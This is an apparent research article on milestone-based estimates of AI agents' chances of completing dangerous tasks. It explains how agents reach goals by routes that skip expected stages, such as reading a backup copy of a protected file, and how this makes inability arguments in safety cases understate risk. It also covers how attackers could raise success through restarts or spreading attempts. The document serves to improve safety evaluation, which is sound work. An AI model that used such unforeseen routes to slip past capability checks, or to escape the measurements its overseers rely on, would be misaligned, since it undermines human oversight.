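# Alternative solution routes and the single-path assumption in milestone-based estimates of AI capability

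## How milestone estimates work and where they assume one path

Milestone-based estimation is a way to work out how likely an AI agent is to complete a long task when complete successes are too rare to measure directly. An evaluator divides the task into stages, measures how often the agent gets through each one, and multiplies the rates. Researchers devised it for dangerous tasks, where a developer may want to show that the chance of success is very small. The multiplication is sound, but the result covers only runs that go through the chosen stages in the chosen order, and an agent may have other ways to reach its goal.

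Australia's Department of Industry, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, describes agents as AI systems that plan what to do, use tools and carry out tasks. Most consist of a language model and a program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program the "agent harness". An agent task has a starting environment, a goal, and a test of whether the agent has reached it. In an end-to-end run, the agent attempts the whole task from the start without help.

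A route is a sequence of states that takes an agent from the start of a task to its goal. Suppose the task is to read a protected file on a company network. The designer expects the agent to find an employee's password, log in to the file server and open the file; this is the intended route. But an unprotected backup may also contain a copy of the file, and an agent that finds that copy doesn't need to log in.

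Such estimates matter most for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a safety case can contain. The simplest is the inability argument, that the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing or does it with negligible probability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adds that the inability must hold "even absent any safeguards".

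In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them. Finally, the developer must argue that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI system are. Clymer and colleagues expect this last step to be difficult, since red teams will miss some strategies and an AI system might devise its own. Goemans and colleagues similarly worry that developers may be unable to foresee novel cyberattacks, and propose watching for them after release.

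*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly argue from inability. Making that argument has already become harder. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay from August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped ruling out dangerous biology capabilities in their most powerful models. An inability argument is still possible for dangerous tasks that agents almost never complete, but it depends on how rarely they succeed.

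### Why rare success is hard to measure

The direct way to estimate an agent's success rate is to run it end to end many times and divide the number of successes by the number of runs. This estimate is right on average, but it takes many runs when success is rare. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, or about 1,000 runs for a rate of one in 1,000. Such a rate can still matter, because an agent that makes 10,000 independent attempts will succeed about ten times.

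The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an average cost of about $10 per run for cyber evaluations with a limit of 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). At that price, getting one success costs about $10,000 if the model succeeds once in 1,000 runs, and about $1 million if it succeeds once in 100,000. Longer tasks cost more. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's research, a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions and a week's work uses billions.

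Evaluators therefore make few full runs of the longest tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs per model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. In other tests, AISI gave each model ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts are enough to show that these models can do the task, but too few to reliably detect a success rate of one in 400, because an agent with that rate would fail all ten about 98% of the time.

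The success rate p also depends on the agent's budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a failed run may only mean that the agent ran out of budget. A success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, harness and budget, and any estimate of it has to keep all three fixed.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). This account follows two later analyses, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

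The evaluator first chooses milestones, intermediate states that mark progress through the task. In the file example, these could be "has the password" and "has logged in", followed by the goal itself. The evaluator then builds a prepared state for each later stage, with the earlier milestones already complete. Without these states, an agent that rarely finds the password would almost never get to attempt the login.

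One source of prepared states is a reference solution, also called a golden solution, which is a worked solution written by a human expert. The evaluator carries out the expert's steps up to the milestone and then hands over to the agent, as Phuong and colleagues did. The other source is the agent's own earlier successes, which Højmark and colleagues used. They ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone and saved each run's text and the number of messages it had left. For the second stage, they picked a successful first-stage run at random, resumed it, and checked whether the agent reached the second milestone before its messages ran out. They did this 100 times, and later stages worked the same way. The number of remaining messages has to carry over because a fresh allowance at every stage would give the agent more budget than it has in a full run.

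Developers of training data use a similar method. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and works toward one milestone at a time. When the agent passes a check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context as the start of the next stage. The method is used to assemble complete demonstrations of long tasks, not to estimate risk.

With the stage rates measured, the evaluator multiplies them. Writing M₁ to Mₙ for the milestones, with the goal as the last, the estimate is

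P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone given that the agent has completed the first.

Multiplying the measured stage rates is a slight simplification. If the agent fails every run at some stage, the measured rate for that stage is zero, which makes the whole product zero, even though a few failures don't prove that success is impossible. Phuong and colleagues instead used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution for each stage rate and so leaves some probability of success after any number of failures. This was necessary because on one task every unaided run failed at every stage.

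If a task has two milestones and the agent reaches each one time in 20, the true success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. In 100 end-to-end runs, there is a 78% chance of no successes. About 95 of the runs fail to reach the first milestone, so they give no information about the second. With the milestone method, the evaluator runs each stage 100 times and can expect about five successes at each. The total compute is similar if the stages are about equally long, but the variance of the estimate is about 9.5 times lower. The standard deviation falls from about 0.5 percentage points, twice the success rate being estimated, to about 0.16.

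Højmark and colleagues prove the general result. With N runs per stage, the variance of the product is approximately p²/N times the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the stages, where pᵢ is the success rate of stage i and p is the product of these rates. For end-to-end runs, the single term 1/p − 1 replaces the sum and is never smaller than it. In the example, the single term is 399 and the sum is 38, a ratio of 10.5. Including the small cross terms that the formula omits lowers the ratio to about 9.5. Splitting the same task into four equally hard stages would reduce the sum to about 14, and eight would reduce it to about 9, so most of the benefit comes from the first few milestones.

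These figures assume that the stage estimates are independent and that a stage is equally hard from every prepared state, but neither is guaranteed. When prepared states come from the agent's own successes, the five or so runs that pass the first stage supply every starting point for the second. If those starting points happen to be poor, the second estimate will be less accurate.

### What the product measures

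The probability that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any events, so multiplying conditional probabilities requires no assumptions about agents or tasks.

Applied to milestones, the rule gives the probability that the run passes all these milestones, in this order, and then reaches the goal. The evaluator wants the probability that the run reaches the goal by any route. The single-path assumption is that every success passes all the listed milestones in the listed order, which makes these two events the same. Højmark and colleagues say explicitly that the method makes this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state it as a condition of their mathematical model: "no milestone is skipped, no alternative route exists".

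If a model can also succeed by a route that skips a milestone, the product of the milestone probabilities is too low, because it omits those successes. An underestimate is the most damaging kind of error in an argument that a model lacks a capability. More runs do not correct it, since they only bring the estimate closer to the probability of success through all the milestones, which is still lower than the probability of success by any route.

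Both analyses connect the method to older techniques for simulating rare events, subset simulation and multilevel splitting, which did not have this problem. An engineer who wants the probability that the load on a beam exceeds 100 units can first estimate how often it exceeds 50, and then how often loads above 50 also exceed 100. Every load above 100 is also above 50, so no failure can skip the intermediate level. But the milestones of an agent task come from a person's idea of how to do the task, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the agent will follow the same route.

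Some current benchmarks also treat the two events as equivalent. *RangeFactory* (2026) generates simulated networks in which an agent attacks up to three machines in sequence. It defines end-to-end success in one place as reaching all three objectives, and in another as verified completion of the final one. The two definitions agree as long as the only way to reach the third machine is through the first two. The designer of a simulated network can try to ensure this, but doing so is much harder for a task set on the open internet.

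The stage rates depend on a separate assumption, which can fail even if there is only one route. The chain rule requires the agent's success rate from the states it reaches by itself, with the knowledge and plans it has at that point. A prepared state may be easier or harder to continue from than one the agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the required link between prepared and real states the transport assumption, and note that the staged tests do not check it.

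One of their examples shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed at the start of each run, leads the agent to adopt a good plan and pass both stages in one run out of 20, and to pass neither stage in the rest. Fresh runs from an expert's prepared state would give 1/20 for each stage and a product of 1/400, while the true rate is 1/20. Resuming the agent's own successful runs with their context intact would avoid this error, since those runs already contain the good plan, but it would not help with a route that misses a milestone.

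### Shortcuts inside a stage and routes around a milestone

Whether an estimate includes an unexpected solution depends on where the solution departs from the intended route, and on how the evaluator grades.

Outcome grading scores a run only by whether the agent reached the goal. Anthropic recommends it for most agent evaluations because agents "regularly find valid approaches that eval designers didn't anticipate", and Google gives similar advice for complex tasks in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. Højmark and colleagues graded full runs by outcome and by a stricter rule that also required the correct value at every milestone in the correct order. The stricter rule makes the single-path assumption true by definition. Milestone estimates tended to be too low when compared with the results of outcome grading.

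An evaluator can also apply outcome grading within a stage. In the file example, the designer may expect the agent to find the password by searching old emails. If the agent finds it in a forgotten script instead, the run still counts as a pass. The measured pass rate for that stage therefore includes shortcuts that nobody thought of, as long as the grader checks only the end state. A grader that requires particular steps would miss these shortcuts, and so would one that relies on the agent to report its progress, if the agent reaches the milestone without saying so.

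An agent that opens the copy in the backup has neither the password nor a login, so it fails the first stage however that milestone is tested, and no later factor in the product can make up for the failure. This is an off-chain success, a run that reaches the goal without passing all the listed milestones in order. Such runs can also occur in ordinary tasks. For example, an agent can usually fix several bugs in a program in any order, but a milestone list that prescribes one order excludes all the others.

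Staged testing can easily hide runs that reach the goal by another route. Evaluators normally stop a stage when the agent reaches the next milestone or uses up its allowance. If an agent starts with the password but goes to the backup instead of logging in, evaluators may record only that it failed to log in. They could detect the success by letting the run continue and checking whether the agent reached the goal, but the run would take longer.

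Each added milestone therefore lowers the variance, though by less than the one before, but also adds another state that a route can bypass. With a few widely spaced milestones, most of the agent's improvisation happens inside stages, where outcome grading can capture it. With no milestones, the method reduces to end-to-end runs.

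## What several routes do to the probability of success

Every successful run either follows the chain of listed milestones or is an off-chain success. No run is both, so the two probabilities add:

P(success) = P(success through the chain) + P(off-chain success)

At best, the milestone method gives the first term on the right and leaves out the second, which is never negative.

The identity also works as a ratio. Let f be the share of successes that follow the chain. The chain term is then f times the true success rate, and dividing by f recovers the true rate:

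P(success) = P(success through the chain) / f

If every success follows the chain, f is 1 and the product needs no correction. If half do, the true rate is twice the product, and if one in 100 does, it is 100 times the product. If none do, the chain term and f are both zero, so dividing one by the other can't give the true rate.

The stage pass rates are not enough to determine f. Suppose an agent has to read the protected file on each of two company networks. On both, it finds the password in one run in 20, and it logs in in one in 20 of those runs. Whenever it gives up on either step, it searches the backups. The first network's backups hold no copy of the file, so the success rate is 1/400. On the second network, the agent finds a copy in a tenth of the runs that would otherwise fail, which raises the success rate to about 10% and lowers f to about 2%. The pass rates are the same on both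 networks because a run that turns to the backups has already failed its stage. To estimate f, an evaluator has to look at complete runs, as the benchmark audits described later do.

### Adding up several routes

The off-chain term can contain many routes. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) treat an agent as a random process that moves from state to state. The probability of one sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since a run follows exactly one sequence, the probability of reaching the goal within t steps, which they write as F(t), is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that get there in time. If 1,000 such sequences each have a probability of one in 100,000, together they give a success rate of 1%.

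Nobody can list every sequence, so evaluators group them into broader routes, such as "log in with the password" and "find a copy in the backups". They can then ask of each route whether it would work if the agent tried it. Two routes may both work in the same run, and simple addition would count that run twice. For routes A and B, the correction is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With a third route C, the sum of the three probabilities counts some runs two or three times. Subtracting the overlap of each pair removes too much, so the overlap of all three has to go back in:

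P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

This is the inclusion–exclusion formula, which extends to any number of routes. Evaluators rarely know the overlaps, but they can still bound the answer:

largest single-route probability ≤ P(at least one route works) ≤ sum of the route probabilities

The lower bound holds because extra routes cannot lower the probability that at least one works. The upper bound, the union bound, holds because adding the routes' probabilities counts each successful run at least once. For three routes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of success lies between 0.1 and 0.17. It is 0.1 if the weaker routes work only when the strongest one does, 0.17 if no two routes ever work in the same run, and about 0.162 if the routes are independent.

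A safety argument needs the upper bound, which is the sum of the routes' probabilities and holds however the routes depend on each other. The sum is also close to the exact probability that at least one route succeeds when the routes are independent and each is unlikely to succeed. For ten such routes at 0.001 each, the sum is 0.01 and the exact probability is 0.00996. But the sum covers only the routes on the list.

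Routes often share a prerequisite, so their chances of success are not independent. An agent attacking a network may need a foothold, meaning initial access to some machine, before any route is open. Suppose the agent gets a foothold in 5% of runs, and each of three routes then works 40% of the time, independently of the others. Each route has an overall probability of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Treating the three as independent would give 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059. The correct figure is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 0.039, because all three routes fail together when the agent has no foothold. With ten such routes, the independence formula gives 0.18, while the true probability stays just under 0.05. The overall probability of success cannot exceed the probability of passing a milestone that every route requires.

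Dependence between routes can also raise the probability that at least one works. If the company keeps the file either on the server or in the backups but never in both, at most one route can work, so the probability of success is exactly the sum of the two routes' probabilities.

Even a method that excludes no route can miss one in practice. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) tests a version of multilevel splitting on a particle moving at random between two wells connected by two channels. The algorithm repeatedly drops the simulated paths that have made the least progress and replaces them with new ones branching off from the rest. It counts paths through either channel, and its estimate is right on average. But when it measures progress by horizontal position, very few runs send their successful paths through the upper channel, and those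 runs give much higher estimates than the others. In one test, six million runs gave an average of 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which would have been 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ without the 1,000 highest estimates. Someone who made only a few hundred runs would probably have seen estimates that agreed fairly well with each other but were several times too low, a problem researchers call "apparent bias".

Milestone tests can go wrong in the same way. The second stage starts from the few runs that succeeded in the first, and these may all have gained the same common kind of foothold, missing a rarer kind that makes the rest of the task easy.

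### A shortcut that the agent notices in one run out of 50

Consider a task with four milestones, the last of which is the goal, and a success rate of 0.1 at each. The product is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. In 2% of runs, however, the agent notices a shortcut that bypasses the first three milestones, and it completes the shortcut half the time. This adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The true success rate is about 0.0101, so the product is too low by a factor of about 100, and f is about 1%. (The 2% of runs that take the shortcut mostly leave the chain, which lowers the chain term very slightly.)

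Repeated runs turn this into a large difference in total risk. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The product gives p = 0.0001, so the chance over 100 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The true value is p = 0.0101, which makes the chance 1 − 0.9899¹⁰⁰, or about 64%.

Testing each stage more times would make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 100 runs per stage, the standard error of the product is about 0.00006. With 1,000 runs, it falls to about 0.00002, which puts the true rate about 500 standard errors above the estimate.

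A shortcut can also greatly reduce the number of steps needed per success. Achille and Soatto point out that an agent which restarts after every t steps needs t/F(t) steps per success on average, where F(t) is the probability of succeeding within t steps. If a full run takes 1,000 steps, the chain alone would need ten million steps per success. With the shortcut, full runs need about 99,000. If the agent notices and completes the shortcut within its first 50 steps, restarting after step 50 lowers the average to 50/0.01 = 5,000 steps. An attacker would not know the best cutoff in advance, but schedules that mix short and long attempts come within a logarithmic factor of the average number of steps needed with the best cutoff.

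The 64% figure depends on the runs being independent. The 2% could be the agent's chance of noticing the shortcut in each run, or the share of networks that have a shortcut, which the agent always notices. Either way, one run on a random network succeeds about 1% of the time, and 100 runs on 100 different networks have a 64% chance of at least one success. But if only 2% of networks have the shortcut, 100 runs on a single network have only about a 3% chance. About 2 percentage points of that come from the chance that the network has the shortcut, since 100 runs would then almost always succeed, and the other point comes from the chain. The total risk therefore depends on whether an attacker spreads the runs across many networks or repeats them on one.

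A shortcut that works much less often than the one in the example can still invalidate a strict safety claim. In a published record of runs on a task called "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, with 97.5% confidence, that this record supports a total risk of at most 1% over 166 independent complete trials, provided that the conditions of their mathematical model hold, including the absence of other routes. They add that the four milestones "need not be the only route to the goal". A shortcut that works once in 10,000 runs would by itself produce a 1.6% risk over those 166 trials, which is above the 1% limit, and the shortcut in the example would produce a risk of about 81%.

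### Why hard tasks are the most sensitive

If c is the probability of success through the chain and q is the probability of an off-chain success, the true rate is 1 + q/c times the chain term. The same q therefore matters far more, proportionally, when c is tiny than when it is large. The table adds an off-chain probability of 0.01 to four-milestone chains of different difficulty.

| Success rate at each milestone | Product | True success rate | True rate divided by product |
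|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.6661 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0725 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.0181 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 101 |

An inability argument usually concerns tasks like the one in the last row. Long tasks tend to fall in that row even when each stage is fairly easy, because ten milestones with a probability of 0.5 each give a product of about 0.001. The probability of completing a two-step shortcut does not shrink in the same way.

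For the same reason, an evaluator cannot measure f on an easy task and apply it to a hard one. Suppose the intended route has four steps and a shortcut has two, and the agent notices and takes the shortcut in 2% of runs. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, about 98% of successes follow the intended route. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, the intended route adds about 0.0001 to the probability of success and the shortcut adds 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002, so only about a third of successes follow the intended route. The shortcut is equally easy to notice in both cases, but harder steps reduce the longer route's chance of success more.

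Adding optional milestones makes the omission worse. Every run that passes a longer list of milestones in order also passes the shorter list, so an extra milestone can only remove runs from the counted event. In the file example, an evaluator might add "has listed the user accounts" before "has the password". If 20% of the runs that follow the original chain skip this step, the probability of the counted event falls by 20%. Five optional milestones, each skipped independently in 20% of those runs, would leave about a third of the original chain's successes in the count, and ten would leave about a tenth.

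The product of the measured pass rates may not show this drop. If the evaluator tells the agent to list the accounts, the agent will probably do so nearly every time, and a pass rate close to 1 barely changes the product. The estimate then describes an agent with extra instructions instead of the agent working alone.

### Trying routes in turn or committing to one

The probability that at least one route works is the success rate of an agent that keeps trying routes until it succeeds or has tried them all. Some agents instead pick one route and stay with it. Take a chain that works with probability 0.2 and another route that works with probability 0.02, independently of the chain. An agent that tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.216. An agent that commits to the chain in 30% of runs and to the other route in 70% succeeds with probability

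0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

If an agent tries only one route, its probability of success is the average of the routes' success rates, weighted by how likely it is to choose each route. This average can never exceed the success rate of the best route. An agent that tries every route does at least as well as the best one, provided that its failures don't spoil later attempts and its budget covers them all.

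The agent often runs out of budget before it has tried every route. If it starts with the weaker route and has enough budget left to try the chain after only a quarter of its failures, its success rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.069. Failed attempts can also change the chances of later ones. They may set off an alarm that closes the remaining routes, or the agent may learn something useful about the network from them.

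An agent's behavior depends partly on the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one prompted them to refine the answer or try something substantially different. Repeated submission improved scores on all five of their main benchmarks. Telling the agent whether its answer was correct helped most on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, and on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. An agent in a real attack often gets this kind of feedback automatically, because it can see whether the file has opened. Agents that are allowed to change course may still repeat themselves, so the researchers ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row to cut down on unproductive loops.

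Later attempts within a long run may also add less than fresh starts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems. They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat this rate at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. These problems have scores to improve and no fixed goal to reach, so the numbers don't apply directly to dangerous tasks, but they suggest that an agent trying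 routes one after another can achieve less than separate runs would with the same budget.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use the term premature commitment for cases in which an agent settles early on one interpretation and this prevents a useful revision. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar behavior in a test where an agent chose, in each of 50 rounds, which of two other agents to give work to. One of the two was better. A standard algorithm for such choices mostly picked the better one but still tried the other occasionally. The language-model agents settled on one within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one.

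*OdysseyArena* (2026) found the same tendency in longer tasks. In 38 of the 47 failed runs its researchers read by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, the agent had settled too early on a poor strategy. The researchers read only failures, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent commits early overall, including when it settles on a good route and appears to work efficiently.

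### When the milestone estimate is too high

The milestone method can overstate the chance of success for an agent that commits to one route. In the example where the chain succeeds with probability 0.2 and the other route with probability 0.02, an evaluator will measure a product of 0.2 if the stage prompts steer the agent onto the chain. Without those prompts, the agent chooses the chain only 30% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.074, so the estimate is 2.7 times too high.

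This is consistent with the identity at the start of the section. An unaided agent succeeds through the chain with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and off the chain with probability 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, for a total of 0.074. About 81% of successes follow the chain. The evaluator's mistake is to use 0.2 for the chain term, because that is the success rate of an agent already on the chain, and an unaided agent must also choose that route.

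Both errors can occur in the same estimate. Let w be the share of unaided runs in which the agent takes the chain, c its success rate when it does, and q the probability that a run succeeds by another route. The true success rate is wc + q, while the steered stage tests give c. The estimate is too high if q is less than (1 − w)c, which means that the routes the agent chooses instead succeed less often than the evaluator's chain. It is too low if q is greater. If the chain in the example worked only once in 10,000 tries and nothing else changed, the true rate would be about 0.014 and the estimate would be about 140 times too low.

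An estimate of c can also exceed the true rate by at most c, so if c is 0.0001, the overestimate is at most 0.0001. The off-chain term is not limited by c. Steering the agent onto the chain therefore barely weakens an argument that success is extremely rare, but missing a route can defeat it.

Advice about which options to take can change how often an agent succeeds. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested an agent on 41 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and gave it advice based on earlier runs of the same tasks. The advice listed points where the agent had to choose between options, along with which options to take and which to avoid. With it, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. An expert's list of milestones is usually less detailed, but it can also make some of the agent's choices for it.

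Other guidance has mixed effects. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), written guidance changed the outcome of 34 out of 165 web tasks. The agent succeeded on 20 that it had failed without the guidance, but failed on 14 that it had previously completed. In one of the new failures, it followed an incomplete hint about finding a nearby place. Stage prompts may likewise send an agent down a route that it carries out badly, when it would have done better by itself. In that case, c understates what the agent can do, even before the evaluator considers the off-chain term.

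An evaluator can test for steering by giving the agent the whole task with and without the list of milestones. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that operate phone apps. Each task has the same starting state and success check in both conditions, but in one the agent also gets a short list of sub-goals. The paper cautions that if the list turns a failure into a success, this shows only the effect of that particular list, and another way of dividing the task might not have helped.

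On tasks where success is very rare, such a comparison would produce too few successes to be useful, but the evaluator can still observe which route the agent starts on. If agents commit to a route as early as they did in the two-option experiment, the opening steps of a few dozen unaided runs would give a rough estimate of w, even if none of those runs succeeded.

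## Experiments comparing milestone estimates with full runs

When an agent completes a task fairly often, an evaluator can check a milestone estimate by running the agent end to end and counting successes. Counting how many of those successes missed a milestone also gives f, the share of successes that follow the chain. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with full runs in 2024, and their comparison remains the most direct test of the milestone method.

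### Ten tasks under two grading rules

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each subtask depends on the result of the one before, a structure that should favor the method. The agents used a terminal, ran Python code and answered logic and math questions. The researchers say they took the tasks mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but they list only four as adapted from it. In one of these four, the agent has to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon. In another task, the agent follows a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

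Each task had two to eight milestones. A milestone was a value that the agent had to submit at a set point, and a program checked whether it was correct. For every task, the researchers made 100 full runs of up to 30 messages each, plus the 100 runs per stage described earlier. Both kinds of run used the same prompt, including the instructions to submit milestones.

They then graded the full runs by outcome and by the stricter ordered rule, which also requires a correct submission at every milestone, in order.

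| Task | Model | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Full runs, ordered rule | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Run to the Moon | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
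| Secret Santa puzzle | GPT-4o | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | GPT-4o | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | GPT-4o | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci number | GPT-4o | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | GPT-4o | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the ordered rule, the observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of ten tasks. Under outcome grading, it was above the interval on seven, and the central estimate was below the observed rate on all ten.

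Two of the seven misses, on the Collatz and Moon tasks, are narrow. The observed rates exceeded the upper limits by less than two percentage points, and with 100 runs they have a standard error of about four points. On the scavenger hunt and the freon task, the observed rates were 31 and 26 points above the upper limits, differences far too large to be chance.

### What the change of rule isolates

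Both observed rates come from the same 100 runs, with the same agent, prompt, message limit and random variation, so they differ only in which runs count as successes. The ordered rule makes the single-path assumption true, so comparing the milestone estimate with the rate under that rule tests the rest of the method, including the prepared states and the multiplication. Any further gap under outcome grading comes from successes that missed a milestone.

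Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 44.4%, the ordered success rate was 46.1% and the outcome success rate was 58.2%. The milestone estimate was therefore 13.8 points too low, and off-chain successes account for 12.1 of those points. Of the 1,000 full runs, 582 reached the right final answer, and 121 of these had missed or misordered a milestone, so f was about 79% overall. It was 100% on the doubling task and 58% on the scavenger hunt.

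The grader recorded the 121 runs as off-chain successes, but some may not have taken a different route. An agent could guess a correct answer, or reach a milestone without submitting it. Højmark and colleagues do not report how many runs fall into each group, so the figure measures how much the milestone list missed, not the number of alternative routes.

The task that failed under both rules, modifying a program twice, had a different problem. Only seven of the 100 first-stage runs passed, and all seven solutions looked poor. Every second-stage run started from one of these seven, and almost none succeeded. When the researchers repeated the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, higher than either observed rate. Changing the starting solution thus raised the estimate about fortyfold, while changing the grading rule only tripled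 the observed rate, from one success to three.

The true rates on this task are also uncertain because there were so few successes. If the true ordered rate were 0.3%, the upper limit of the estimate, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about 26% of the time, but three or more only about 0.4% of the time. The three successes under outcome grading are therefore much stronger evidence that the estimate was too low than a single success would be.

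### Why successful runs missed milestones

The researchers give four reasons why a run can succeed without passing the listed milestones.

An agent may complete the milestones in a different order from the one listed. In "Build product", one of the tasks that Phuong and colleagues used, the second milestone is signing up for a recipe data service and the third is installing Flask, a tool for building websites, but an agent could install Flask first. The order can also vary in crosswords and in a public bug-fixing task from METR, an organization that tests AI agents.

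An agent may also not need to pass every milestone. One of the ten tasks had a step with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still pass that step one time in 12 by guessing. On an easy task, this adds little. But if an agent passed the earlier milestones only once in 1,000 runs and guessed in all the others, it would pass the step about 8.4% of the time, which is 84 times the milestone estimate. Guessing helps much less when the answer is something like a long password.

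*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar case. It divides each of 40 hacking exercises into questions, and the last answer is the secret string that proves success. In one published example, GPT-4o failed to name the file containing a security flaw but answered every later question correctly and found the string. A strict list of milestones would count this run as a failure at the second step, although the next question helped the agent recover by naming the file.

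Another cause is an approach that the evaluator did not foresee. In one math problem, probably the one about running to the Moon, the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometers per hour, but it used marathons per hour. This approach is valid, but the agent never produces the speed that the milestone requires.

Finally, an agent may make progress that the grader does not record. It may submit a milestone in the wrong format or fail to submit it. Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, and in a few runs they gave the correct output of a long program without having run it. Checking the state of the machine would detect some of the missing submissions but not the unwritten reasoning. These runs may follow the intended route exactly, so the error comes from the measurement. The estimate is still too low, because the stage tests rely on the same submissions.

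### Tasks with one plausible route

The researchers cite another task from Phuong and colleagues, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, as one that suits the milestone method. Its milestones are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. No other order seems possible, and the researchers found it hard to imagine another way of doing the task, so they expected the milestone method to be more precise than full runs here. However, an agent could write a short program that creates a key and derives an address from it, without downloading a wallet, so whether a task has only one route depends partly on what the agent can do.

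Puzzles with fixed rules offer firmer examples. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and there is only one shortest solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes estimating a model's success rate per step from a random sample of steps, then using that rate to predict success over the whole puzzle. Researchers know every state in the solution in advance, so they can test the model on any step without having it complete the earlier ones. The paper cautions that success per step may be harder to estimate efficiently on other problems.

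Successful routes vary on more open-ended tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful runs by different models on a large agent benchmark, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The average similarity was above 0.6 on 58% of the tasks, so successful runs often have much in common, but a similarity of 0.6 leaves room for differences that would invalidate a chain of milestones. The measure also doesn't account for order, and it covers only the routes those models took.

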